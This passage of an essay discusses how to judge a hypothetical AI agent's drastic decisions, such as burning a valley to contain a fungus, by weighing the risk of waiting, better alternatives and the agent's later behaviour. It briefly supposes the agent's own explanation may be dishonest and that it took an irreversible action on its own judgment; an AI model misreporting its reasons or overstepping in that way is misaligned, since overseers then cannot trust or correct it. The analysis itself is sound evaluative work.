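They also need to know how dangerous waiting would have been. Burning the valley before the leaf arrived looks much more like a blunder if the fungus was spreading slowly than if it was about to escape.

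The last question is whether there was a better option that the agent could have found and carried out with what it had at the time. A fire may have been better than waiting and still have been a mistake, if closing the roads would have held the fungus back at a twentieth of the cost. A move that would have won more points than one of AlphaGo's slack moves counts as better only if it was also at least as likely to win the game.

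The agent's own explanation may not settle these questions, since it could be mistaken or dishonest. Watching what the agent does next is more informative. If it gave every field the same dose because the tests were noisy, the doses should begin to differ as more results come in. If they are still the same after a hundred good tests, the agent has either found another reason for the uniform dose or never had one. If it closed the roads to buy time, it should be asking for leaves to test. If it sprayed one row as a test, it should plan to act differently depending on whether the fungus dies.
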